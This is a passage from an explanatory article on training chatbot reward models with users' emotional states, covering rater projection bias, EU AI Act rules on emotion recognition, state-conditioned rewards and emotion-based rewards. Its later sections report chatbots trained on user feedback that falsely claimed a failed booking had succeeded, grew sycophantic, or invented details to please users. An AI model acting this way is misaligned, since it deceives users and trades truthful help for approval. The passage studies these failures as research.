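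Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, give this a simple mathematical form. If a person is now in state $s'$ and has to predict how much they will value $y$ in state $s$, their prediction is

$$\tilde u(y,s \mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(y,s) + \alpha\,u(y,s')$$

where $u$ is the true value and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. At $\alpha=0$ the prediction is right, and at $\alpha=1$ the person assumes that they will want exactly what they want now.

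Suppose a calm rater predicts a distressed user's wishes in the same way, with the utilities from the previous section. For the distressed user, comfort is worth 1, the mixed answer 0.8 and the plan 0. The rater, who would personally want the plan, estimates these values as $1-\alpha$ for comfort, 0.8 for the mixed answer and $\alpha$ for the plan. The rater therefore prefers the mixed answer to comfort if $\alpha$ is above 0.2, and also prefers the plan to comfort if $\alpha$ is above 0.5. A rater who sincerely tries to help could still give the wrong label.

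The formula describes predictions about oneself, but people seem to make similar errors about others. Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003), in *Social Projection of Transient Drive States*, asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water. Compared with people who had not yet exercised, those who had just exercised were more likely to think that thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger.

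But thirst is a much simpler state than distress, and the error might go the other way for chatbot answers. In the experiments on online support described earlier, readers assumed that people mainly wanted comfort, even when those people had asked for a new perspective. Calm raters might therefore recommend too much comfort to some users.

The safest approach is to collect the label from the user while the state lasts. Asking the woman on Wednesday what she wanted on Sunday would produce the same gap, because she would be judging a hot state from a cold one. Researchers could then ask calm raters to guess which of the same answers distressed users chose, and measure how far the guesses differ from the actual choices.

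### Cost, consent and the law

Labels from distressed users are slow to collect because researchers have to wait until users are distressed. If participants are distressed in one session out of ten and give one label per session, collecting 170 labels in that state takes about 1,700 sessions. Repeating the same comparison with the same person on several days requires even more sessions.

Inducing distress with an upsetting film or memory would be quicker, but it needs ethical review, informed consent and support for anyone who reacts badly. The induced feeling may also be milder than real distress, or different in kind. Even a study of natural distress has to leave some people out, because nobody should have to compare two chatbot replies during a crisis. The data will therefore be scarcest for the users with the most at stake. Shimgekar and colleagues, for example, excluded people with substantial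 psychological distress, and their chatbot switched to crisis guidance if a participant mentioned self-harm.

A record of someone's emotions can also be used against them. In Wei and colleagues' main experiment, a chatbot argued against opinions held by 24 people. When it secretly received their heart-rate and pupil data, they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across the whole study, including conversations after participants learned about the sensing, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without. Only the chatbot with the data was told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so these instructions may explain some of the effect. Still, data collected to improve labels could serve other purposes, which is a good reason to store as little as possible and delete it early.

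In the European Union, the choice of method also has legal consequences. The AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The law firm CMS confirms in its summary, *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, that the ban does not cover inferring emotion from written text alone.

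The ban probably covers paid raters. *EU AI Act unpacked 25*, by the law firm Freshfields, explains that "workplace" means any setting where someone works, which would seem to include a contractor's home. It also lists typing patterns as biometric data, so software could look for sadness in a rater's words but not in their typing rhythm. The Commission's examples of emotions include satisfaction, so a developer who used a webcam or EEG to detect whether paid raters were satisfied with an answer might break the law, even if they did so only to predict preferences.

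The guidelines count fatigue as a physical state, so a developer may use a camera to detect that a rater is tired, but not that the rater is sad. Stress is harder to classify because it is both physical and emotional.

When raters choose their own mood on a form, no AI system infers it, so this ban does not apply. Data protection law still applies, and a series of low mood ratings could reveal something about a worker's health. Raters may also feel unable to refuse a request from the company that pays them. For many purposes, instead of recording emotions, a developer could log how long raters have worked, when they last had a break and how much distressing material they have just read.

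The rules for users depend on whether they are at work or in education. Elsewhere, the Act generally allows emotion recognition from biometric data but classes it as high-risk. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The amendments did not change the start date of the Act's separate transparency duties, which include rules for emotion recognition and have applied since 2 August 2026 (Morais Leitão, 2026). But if the woman who has fallen behind describes her problem to a chatbot that her employer provides, a system that infers distress from her voice could fall under the same ban that protects paid raters.

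## Reward models that take the user's state as an input

A developer who records the user's state $s$ with each preference label can use the labels to train a state-conditioned reward, $r(x,y,s)$. For the woman who has fallen behind at work, this reward can rank the plan first when she is calm and comfort first when she is distressed.

Each state's ranking now rests on fewer labels. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, reduce a similar problem for robots by separating what a person values from what the situation makes important. Someone may always put safety ahead of speed, but the robot's distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. They first teach the robot how the situation changes the importance of each feature, then how the person trades the features off. With simulated users, this took a tenth as many preference comparisons as methods that had to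 learn the effect of context by themselves. A person's mood might change what matters in the same way. The woman may always want to catch up at work, while her distress changes how much reassurance matters.

Harry and colleagues argue that a reward model should give an answer the same score whoever the user is, just as a school shouldn't mark a teacher down for having struggling students. But they also want language models to adapt to the user's state. These aims conflict because if each answer's score is the same in every state, the highest-scoring answer is too, and training doesn't reward the model for adapting. They end by calling for reward models that respond consistently to psychological context, which is closer to what adaptation requires.

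### Ways to supply the state

The simplest way to give a reward model the user's state is to describe it in the prompt. An existing model can process the description without further training, but may not use it appropriately. When Harry and colleagues tried this with 127 questions, two of their three reward models lowered their scores about as much for a driven, assertive user as for a distressed one (by 1.11 and 1.08 standard deviations in one model, and 1.02 and 1.12 in the other). The presence of a description seems to have affected the scores more than its content did. A model needs labels from people in different states to learn how distress should affect the choice of answer.

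A developer can also put the user's past comparisons in the prompt and let the model infer what the user wants. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in these examples to test whether reward models learn from them. The swapped examples describe someone with the opposite tastes, yet 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. The models did use the examples, which raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% on one dataset. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the person had asked. Such a model might learn that the woman asks about work on Sundays but miss that she chooses differently then.

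To fix this, they write each comparison into a small set of the model's weights, moving those weights towards the features of the chosen answer and away from those of the rejected one. Reversing a label therefore reverses the change to the weights. The method improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

A reward model can also represent the person by a learned vector, a list of numbers $z$, and compute $r(x,y,z)$. In variational preference learning, introduced in 2024, an encoder turns some of a user's comparisons into a probability distribution over $z$, and the reward model uses $z$ to predict that user's other choices. Wang and colleagues warn that a single vector may lose detail and that language models can have difficulty using one.

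These vectors usually describe a trait, because the method gives each person one vector however their mood varies. The same is true of the personal weights in Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), *One Adapts to Any*, where user $i$ has the reward

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_k w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

All users share the base rewards $\phi_k$, and the method learns each user's weights $w_{i,k}$ from a few of their labels. A developer could treat the woman on Sunday and on Wednesday as two users, but would then need labels from her in both states. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the user vector in two. One part stores long-term preferences, and the system rebuilds the other for each query from past records, favouring relevant and recent ones. The system generates text and has no reward model, but the same split could separate a trait from a state.

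A person's state can also change during a conversation, so a system may do better to keep a probability for each possible state and update it after every message. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, built a counselling chatbot called PUMA on this principle. If $b_t(s)$ is the system's belief that the user is in state $s$ at turn $t$, the update is

$$b_t(s) \;\propto\; p(o_t \mid s)\sum_{s'} p(s \mid s', a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s')$$

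The sum predicts the current state from the previous belief and the system's last reply, $a_{t-1}$. The factor $p(o_t \mid s)$ then weights each state in that prediction by how likely the new message $o_t$ would be in it.

Weak evidence can add up. Suppose the system starts with a 40% belief that the woman is distressed, and she sends three curt messages, each twice as likely to come from a distressed person as from a calm one. If her state doesn't change and each message is separate evidence, the belief rises to 57% after the first message, 73% after the second, and 84% after the third.

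Luo and colleagues tested PUMA on counselling sessions where the state was one of three stages of readiness to change a habit. It identified the current stage 68.9% of the time, only slightly more often than a language model with a long prompt (66.7%). It predicted the next stage correctly 61% of the time in the first few turns and 76% after the tenth, as one would expect if evidence accumulates. Mood may be harder to track because it can change faster than readiness to give up smoking.

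*Echo-N1* (2025) applies a similar idea to the reward itself. It describes people's wish for empathy as highly volatile, depending on recent events, health and passing emotions. Its reward model infers from the conversation what the user needs at that moment, then evaluates whether the answer's emotional approach fits. Like any estimate from text, this inference is limited to what the conversation reveals.

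### HyperTrace: separate short-term and long-term hypotheses

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, address the problem that a person's current need can differ from their long-term preferences. Their system doesn't train a reward model. It prompts a language model to write hypotheses about what the user wants, such as "prefers concise implementation details", and adjusts their weights as the user chooses between answers. It works as follows:

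1. A filter skips turns that reveal no useful preference, such as greetings. In the PRISM dataset it skipped 49% of them.
2. At the first useful message of a session, the system retrieves the five stored hypotheses closest to the topic. The language model decides, one by one, whether to reuse each or write a new one.
3. At later turns, the language model revises or replaces the hypotheses. It then scores the available answers as if each hypothesis were true, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns these scores into the probability of the choice the user made. The system multiplies each hypothesis's weight by that probability and rescales the weights to sum to one.
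4. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the system resamples, keeping more copies of the stronger ones. It merges near-duplicates and fills the empty places with hypotheses about other aspects of the answers.
5. At the end of the session, the system blends the weights into its long-term memory.

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely at first: that the woman wants comfort and that she wants a plan. She then chooses comfort, which had a probability of 0.8 if she wants comfort and 0.3 if she wants a plan. The probability that she wants comfort rises from 50% to 73%, and a second choice of the same kind raises it to 88%.

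Shen and colleagues tested HyperTrace on 50 people from PRISM and 50 simulated users from another dataset, PersonaMem-v2. After 20 turns, it predicted 61% of the PRISM users' choices, compared with 54% for the best alternative, which kept a running summary of preferences. On PersonaMem-v2 the figures were 38% and 30%. Accuracy on PRISM fell to 55% when HyperTrace kept only the five current hypotheses, with no long-term store, and also when it copied the session's weights into memory without blending them. Long-term memory seems to help, though 50 users is a small sample.

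The short-term hypotheses track what a user wants for a topic, not how the user feels. This matters most when the session ends. If $p$ is a hypothesis's weight in memory and $w$ its weight at the end of the session, the new memory weight is

$$p' = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha w, \qquad \alpha = \big(1-e^{-n}\big)\sqrt{1-H}$$

where $n$ is the number of turns the system used and $H$ measures how evenly the weights are spread, from 0 (all on one hypothesis) to 1 (perfectly even). Three consistent choices on Sunday night might leave 88% of the weight on comfort and 3% on each of the other four hypotheses. Then $\alpha$ is about 0.78, so one bad evening would largely overwrite the older weights. The system would file the hypothesis under a topic such as work and could retrieve it on Wednesday, when she asks about work again but wants a plan. Labelling each hypothesis with the user's state as well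 as the topic would be a natural fix, provided that something records the state.

### When more personal context makes answers worse

Giving a model more information about a person doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, but it had notes about the person's life and preferences for only one of them. When the model was instructed to use the notes only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, people preferred the personalised version 43% of the time and the other version 41%. When it was instructed to use them wherever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. The researchers had selected pairs in which the notes made a substantial difference, so these figures don't describe ordinary questions.

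Automatic judges favoured personalised answers more than people did. On pairs where people had a strong preference, people chose the personalised answer 45% of the time, a GPT-5.2 judge 67% and a widely used reward model 81%. Training a chatbot on either judge would probably encourage it to mention personal details more often than people want. The same could happen with moods if a reward model learned to favour any answer that remarks on how stressed the user sounds.

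The researchers' reward model, $r(x,y,M)$, takes the notes $M$ as an input. A language model scores the two answers on about a dozen features, including whether the notes are relevant and whether the answer makes unwarranted assumptions about the person. A logistic regression then learns from people's choices how much weight to give each feature. The reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences of people it had not seen in training. A zero-shot judge, which was not trained on the choices, predicted 59.6% with the written criteria and 58.1% without them.

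Much of the gain came from general features unrelated to memory. The two largest weights were for having more headings and being longer, and a version using only general features like these reached 67.0%. The memory features added the remaining 5.8 points, or about 17 more correct predictions across the 291 pairs.

The paper describes 72.8% as close to the 73.9% of strong preferences that people repeated three days later, but that repeat rate isn't necessarily the limit on a model's accuracy. If people had an 85% chance of choosing their usual answer on every pair, they would agree with themselves about 74% of the time, and a perfect model could predict 85% of their choices. If they were certain about some pairs and chose at random on the rest, the limit would be 74%. Both limits assume that the model can't tell what changed between the two occasions. If mood caused the changes, a model with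 a record of mood could exceed these limits.

### Why discounting old labels suits drift but not moods

Some methods allow for changing preferences without recording any state, by giving recent labels more weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons, by multiplying the loss for each label by

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

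where $t$ is when the person gave the label, $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a label counts about half as much as one given 14 steps later. They call the method non-stationary DPO.

The experiments on non-stationary DPO simulated drift by using one reward model to label the data up to a certain point and a different one to label the rest. When most preferences changed and the change came late, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old ones, and non-stationary DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate. When nothing changed, the two performed equally well. The method would suit someone who has come to dislike reassurance, whatever their mood, after a year of using chatbots.

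A mood that returns is different, because the old labels become relevant again. Suppose the woman labels one answer every evening, is distressed on Sundays and calm on other days, and $\gamma$ is 0.8 per day. On the next Sunday, last Sunday's label has only 6.6% of the week's total weight, compared with 14% if all seven labels counted equally. On Monday, when she is calm again, the label from the night before has the most weight, at 25%. Discounting therefore gives her distressed choices the least weight when she is about to be distressed again.

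The method's mathematical guarantee fails for the same reason. For a simplified class of policies, Son and colleagues prove that the loss from imperfect learning is at most proportional to

$$B^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4}$$

(ignoring logarithmic factors), where $n$ is the number of labels and $B$ is an upper bound on the total distance preferences have moved. After one lasting change, $B$ stays fixed and the limit shrinks as labels accumulate. A mood that changes weekly adds to $B$ every week, so $B$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the limit grows as $n^{1/4}$, which means it no longer guarantees anything.

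Using the date as an input might be a simple alternative. Son and colleagues added the time step to the prompt and found little benefit, but their time steps only counted upwards. The day of the week could be more useful for a mood that returns on Sundays. Cao and colleagues' text generator avoids part of the problem by using relevance as well as age, so an old record that closely resembles the current query can still influence the output. This wouldn't help when the woman types the same words in both moods.

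*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes the key challenge for adaptive systems as separating stable signal from transient noise. That is right for learning the woman's long-term preferences, but a system deciding how to answer her tonight needs the transient information that this distinction treats as noise.

### Models often miss that a preference has changed

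Li and colleagues' HorizonBench tests whether language models can work out a user's current preferences from a long history. The correct answer is the one that best fits the user's present state, defined as a list of preferences that stays fixed until a life event changes some of them. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not the change in preference.

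The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversation. Each question has five answer choices, and if the user's preference has changed, one of them usually fits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Scores this low are possible because Li and colleagues kept only the questions that all five models in a preliminary check got wrong without seeing the history.

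All 25 models chose the outdated answer more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly. On average, it made up 29.2% of wrong answers, against an expected 25%. Accuracy was also 2.7 percentage points lower for preferences that had changed than for those that had not. These differences are consistent but small, and the models' main difficulty was finding the right preference at all.

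The problem persists in newer models. On 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. Reducing the history to the relevant conversations did not help. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with those shorter histories. The questions are answerable, since most annotators picked the intended preference for 87% of 60 sampled questions when they saw the old preference and the conversation about the life event.

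HorizonBench tests lasting changes after life events, not moods. A test for moods would need questions where the old answer becomes right again, because a model that always trusts the newest evidence could do well on HorizonBench and still assume on Wednesday that the user's mood from Sunday hasn't passed. The benefit of one explicit sentence probably applies to moods too, which suggests that asking users what they want may work better than inferring it.

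### How accurate a mood detector has to be

If users don't say how they feel, a developer may use a detector. Suppose that it identifies each state correctly with probability $a$, and take the earlier example in which users are calm 60% of the time. The right specialised answer (the plan for calm users, comfort for distressed ones) is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and the mixed answer is always worth 0.8. A policy that acts on every reading earns

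$$a \times 1 + (1-a)\times 0 = a$$

so it beats the mixed answer only if the detector is more than 80% accurate.

A calibrated policy does better by considering how likely each reading is to be right. It gives the plan only if the chance that the user is calm is above 80%, comfort only if the chance of distress is above 80%, and the mixed answer otherwise. With a 70% detector, a "calm" reading is right with probability

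$$\frac{0.6\times0.7}{0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.3} \approx 0.78$$

and a "distressed" reading with probability 0.61. Neither passes 80%, so the policy ignores the detector and always gives the mixed answer. With an 80% detector, the probabilities are 0.86 and 0.73. The policy then gives the plan after a "calm" reading and the mixed answer after a "distressed" one, and earns $0.48 + 0.44\times0.8$, or about 0.83.

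| Detector accuracy | Acting on every reading | Always giving the mixed answer | Calibrated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The detector begins to help at about 73% accuracy, and the policy starts offering comfort at about 86%. Offering comfort requires higher accuracy because distress is less common, so more of the "distressed" readings are false alarms. The museum study achieved 66% accuracy from the faces of people pressing keys, which would be too low. But these thresholds depend heavily on how good the mixed answer is. If it were worth only 0.6, any detector better than chance would help.

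Training a reward model on the detector's readings would produce a policy that acts on every reading, not the calibrated policy. After a "distressed" reading from the 80% detector, 73% of users are distressed. If users label consistently, comfort wins 73% of its comparisons and training favours it, although the mixed answer is worth more on average. As with the reward model without $s$, the comparisons don't record how strongly users prefer one answer to another.

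A better method is to train on accurately recorded states, then, when the user asks, weight the reward for each state by the detector's probability of that state. But this requires rewards in different states to use the same unit, and Bradley-Terry training sets the gap between two answers' scores by how consistently people choose one over the other. If distressed people choose more erratically, the gaps between their scores shrink and their needs count for less. Suppose the fitted scores are five times the utilities for calm users but equal to them for distressed users. At a 60% chance of calm, the plan averages 3.0 and the mixed answer 2.7, so the policy picks the plan. With a factor of five in both states, the mixed answer would average 4.0 and the plan 3.0, so the policy would pick the mixed answer.

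### What perfect records would leave undetermined

Even if every label came with a perfect record of the user's state, and people chose equally consistently in every state, one part of the reward would still be missing. Take any reward $r$ and add an arbitrary amount $c$ that depends on the prompt and the state but not on the answer:

$$r'(x,y,s) = r(x,y,s) + c(x,s)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores in the same state. Because $c$ cancels out of that difference, $r$ and $r'$ predict the same labels. Comparisons made within a state can't determine $c$, however many there are, so they can't show whether it is better to be calm or distressed.

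For a single answer this does no harm, even if the policy is unsure of the state and averages over it. The constant starts to matter when an answer changes the user's next state and training counts what happens afterwards. The total value of an answer is then

$$Q(y) = r(x,y,s) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,y)\,V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the best answer in the next state $s'$, including that state's $c$.

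Suppose the woman is distressed, so comfort scores 1 and the mixed answer scores 0.8. She has a 30% chance of being calm by her next message after comfort, and a 60% chance after the mixed answer. The best answer to that next message scores 1 in either state, so comfort has the higher total over the two messages, 2.0 to 1.8. Adding a constant $c$ to every score in the calm state doesn't change how well the scores fit the labels, but it changes the totals to $2 + 0.3c$ for comfort and $1.8 + 0.6c$ for the mixed answer. The mixed answer then has the higher total if $c$ is above about 0.67.

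The missing constant could also do harm. If the two chances were swapped, so that comfort were the more calming answer, a $c$ below about −0.67 would lead the policy to choose the mixed answer, even though comfort would also be better for her now. Nobody would have chosen this value, which would depend on accidents such as the network's starting weights.

Comparisons across states could supply what is missing. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues ask people to compare scenes with different contexts, such as a robot near a laptop with a full mug or an empty one. People can look at both scenes at once, but the woman would have to judge one mood while in the other, with the errors that the hot-cold empathy gap predicts. Ratings on a fixed scale in each state would avoid the direct comparison, but higher ratings on calm days might mean either that she is better off or that she rates everything more generously.

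A developer can instead specify the goal separately. Luo and colleagues' system chooses each reply partly by how well the user's predicted response matches a set of preferred outcomes, which do not come from the user's choices between answers. In their counselling sessions, the aim was to make clients more ready to change. A general chatbot has no such agreed aim, so a developer setting $c$ would have to decide how much to influence users' moods and in which direction.

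## Using the user's emotional reaction as the reward

A developer can also skip preference labels and reward the model for how the user feels after its answer. The answer earns a high reward if the woman who has fallen behind at work sounds relieved in her next message, and a low one if she sounds worse. This method requires a way to measure her reaction, but nobody has to compare answers or record her mood in advance. Three recent systems measure reactions in different ways, and two of them train on simulated users, whose emotions a program can report directly.

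### RLVER: rewarding the final emotion score

*RLVER* uses a simulator called SAGE, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, built to test chatbots. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays a user with a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting only to vent. After each reply, the simulator reasons about how this person would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the next message. The conversation lasts at most ten turns and stops early if the score falls to zero. The reward is the last score, $e_T$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

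$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 scenarios about problems such as academic stress and conflicts with other people. They prompted it to improve a friend's mood or become closer to the friend. In the most successful version, the model wrote out its thoughts before each reply. Its average score on SAGE's benchmark rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of five leading models from mid-2025. The share of conversations ending with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model's mathematics results hardly changed.

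DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned what DeepSeek-V3 rewards. On everyday chat, which was not part of the training, the model's score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, but Gemini scored 83.3. The gap was 21 points, compared with 3 on the emotional conversations. Some of what the model learned evidently didn't carry over, though skill at consoling people might not help much with small talk.

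Training also changed the model's style. At first, nearly everything it tried, including its attempts at empathy, lowered the simulated user's score. It learned to praise the user and to respond to feelings the user had only implied. It rarely gave advice at any stage of training, but its advice went from lowering the score to raising it. This style would probably suit the woman better on Sunday than on Wednesday.

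The researchers also tried a more reserved simulated user, which accepted 33% of the model's strategies instead of 52% and revealed less about its feelings and needs. Training with this user produced a worse model, even when the test also used reserved users (it scored 44.7, against 59.6 for the model trained with the more open user). Real people often hint at emotional needs instead of stating them, so the simulator that gives the best training results may not be the most realistic one.

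### The emotion advantage: comparing reactions to several replies

A final emotion score depends partly on how upset the user was to begin with and how serious the problem is. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, allow for this by comparing several replies to the same message. Their system, LUSTER, helps people with practical tasks such as finding and booking a hotel. At each turn it generates several replies, and a simulated user reacts to each with one of seven emotions. A positive emotion counts as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The reward for reply $i$, which they call the emotion advantage, is

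$$A_i = \frac{m_i - \bar m}{\sigma_m}$$

where $m_i$ is the value of the reaction to that reply, and $\bar m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation across all the replies.

Suppose the hotel is full. Three of four replies leave the user dissatisfied, and the fourth leaves them neutral. The mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the fourth reply earns about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. The system is rewarded for softening bad news, even though the user isn't happy. But the fourth reply would also have earned 1.7 if it had delighted the user. Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how much better one reaction is than another. Preference labels also lack this information.

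LUSTER first learned from 8,438 human conversations with emotion labels. Feng and colleagues then trained it with simulated users, adding a second reward for completing the user's task. They tested each version in 3,000 simulated conversations:

| Version | Tasks completed | Average user sentiment (−1 to 1) | Missing or invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion labels or rewards | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
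| Emotion labels only | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Labels and emotion reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Labels and task reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Labels and both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

The emotion reward alone produced the happiest simulated users but the fewest completed tasks, which shows that a user's reaction can improve while the help gets worse. Feng and colleagues suggest that the simulated users may respond well to a reply even when its details are incomplete or invented. The same reward doesn't always reduce task completion, and it slightly increased a different language model's completion rate, from 47.5% to 49.8%.

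Feng and colleagues also paid people to try the system and collected about 100 usable ratings per version. People rated how they felt afterwards at 4.22 out of 5 for the full system and 4.05 for the version without emotion labels or rewards. The difference is small, and the researchers report statistical significance only against an older system. The simpler version also lacked the task reward, so the emotion reward may not explain the difference. Nobody in this test used the version trained on the emotion reward alone, so the results don't show whether real users would have liked that version as much as the simulated ones did.

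### ARF-RLHF: reading satisfaction from the next message

Zhang (2026), in *ARF-RLHF*, proposes a method for real users that works from what they write next. A small language model reads the user's follow-up message and estimates the probability that it is positive, neutral or negative. The satisfaction score is

$$S = P(\text{positive}) - P(\text{negative})$$

A message that is 2% likely to be positive, 90% neutral and 8% negative scores −0.06, so it has little effect on training. A second scorer learns to predict satisfaction from the prompt and the answer, so it can score new answers before anyone replies. It keeps learning as feedback arrives, with some older examples mixed in so that it doesn't forget them.

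The method then adds up the scores over a conversation, giving later turns less weight:

$$S_{\text{total}} = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \gamma^{\,j-1} S_j$$

The policy learns from the difference between this total for its new answers and the total for earlier ones. (The published formula subtracts the new total from the old one, which would reward worse answers, so this is presumably a misprint.)

The first scorer's accuracy ranges from 70% on a set of everyday dialogues to 76% on people's accounts of emotional experiences. But the labels in these datasets describe the emotion in a text, not whether its writer liked a chatbot's answer. Suppose the woman receives an excellent plan and replies, "I can't believe I let it get this bad." The scorer could correctly detect a negative emotion and penalise the plan because of it. Its accuracy at measuring satisfaction with an answer may therefore be well below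 70%.

Zhang also reports that the method tracks changing preferences, but no person's preferences changed in the experiment. Every 500 training steps, Zhang switched to a different dataset, moving from general instructions to mathematics, commonsense questions and conversation. Once more than two datasets overlapped, Zhang made the feedback on the earliest one negative, and the scorer lowered its scores for that material. This shows that the scorer can unlearn an old pattern, which would help with preference drift, but it doesn't show how the scorer would handle moods that return.

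On average, the method beat PPO by 3.3% and DPO by 7.6%, but the same automatic scorer supplied the training preferences and graded the results. On a dataset with human labels, the advantage over DPO disappeared. GPT-5 rated the new method's answers above the original model's 54% of the time, compared with 57% for DPO. Zhang acknowledges that the evaluation included no human judges.

### Rewarding a change in the user's state

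As the previous section showed, comparisons made within one mood can't determine whether it is better to be calm or distressed. An emotion score settles the question by putting every state on one scale. Take the earlier example in which the distressed woman has a 30% chance of being calm by her next message after comfort and a 60% chance after the mixed answer. If a scorer gives calm users 80 points and distressed users 30, the expected rewards are

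$$\text{comfort: } 0.3\times80 + 0.7\times30 = 45 \qquad \text{mixed: } 0.6\times80 + 0.4\times30 = 60$$

Training therefore favours the mixed answer, although she would choose comfort. The mixed answer might be good for her, since she is more likely to feel better afterwards. But the reward doesn't depend on what she wants or whether the answer is true. A third reply might assure her, without any evidence, that her manager won't mind. If that calmed her 90% of the time, it would earn a reward of 75, more than either of the others.

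Someone has to decide which emotions score higher. Scoring calm above distress treats distress as something to remove, which is often what people want. But someone who ignores a dangerous symptom may need to be more worried, and someone who is grieving may not want to be cheered up.

Newer methods try to reward more than relief. Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, argue that people often need soothing first and guidance later. Their method, NeMo, measures how much a simulated user's emotions ($\Delta_{\text{emo}}$) and thinking about the problem ($\Delta_{\text{cog}}$) improve over the next one to three turns. The reward is

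$$r = (1-w)\,\Delta_{\text{emo}} + w\,\Delta_{\text{cog}}$$

where $w$ depends on the user's current arousal. Guidance counts most at a moderate level of arousal, and comfort counts most when arousal is very high or very low. This makes it a state-conditioned reward.

If one measure improves while the other gets worse, NeMo gives each a weight of one half. Bo and colleagues say this stops a gain in one from offsetting harm to the other, but a gain of 10 and a loss of 4 would still produce a reward of 3.

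NeMo averaged 79.1 across the two measures, compared with 66.9 for RLVER. But these scores come from the simulator NeMo was trained with, in which someone who needs more comfort wants less guidance. In Pauw and colleagues' study, the stronger people's emotions were, the more comfort and the more help rethinking the situation they wanted. A model could therefore score well in the simulator while giving distressed people less help than they want.

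*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another extension of RLVER, in which a separate model writes new scoring criteria for each turn. It recommends monitoring for manipulation, because a reward that adapts to the user can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive.

### Reacting to the news instead of the answer

A user's emotional reaction may reflect the news in a reply rather than the quality of the reply. If a chatbot correctly tells a user that she has missed a deadline, she will probably feel worse than if it had not mentioned it. Comparing several replies, as LUSTER does, solves this only if they all deliver the same news. If one reply leaves the news out, the comparison favours that reply.

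*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem with simulated users who gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one task, a chatbot tried to make a booking and ran into an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training on these ratings, the chatbot often either claimed that the booking had succeeded or discouraged the user from making it.

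A similar bias appeared among real users of Meta's chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart emoji. The model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot turns them down. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, so the researchers used a separate safety reward to correct the bias.

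Hearts are also rare, with only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receiving one. The reward model treated messages without a heart as negative examples, so a satisfied user who sent nothing looked the same as an annoyed one. Even so, across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live use.

Training the chatbot to earn hearts had harmful side effects, even though the hearts could be predicted accurately. Han and colleagues trained two new versions, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. In a live test, hearts increased by 9.7% and 28%, respectively. Both versions scored lower than the original on helpfulness and safety, and the version with the larger weight was the less helpful of the two. The chatbot's tone also became bubblier. With too much weight on hearts, it learned to repeat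 closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often used a heart to end a conversation.

### How realistic are simulated emotions?

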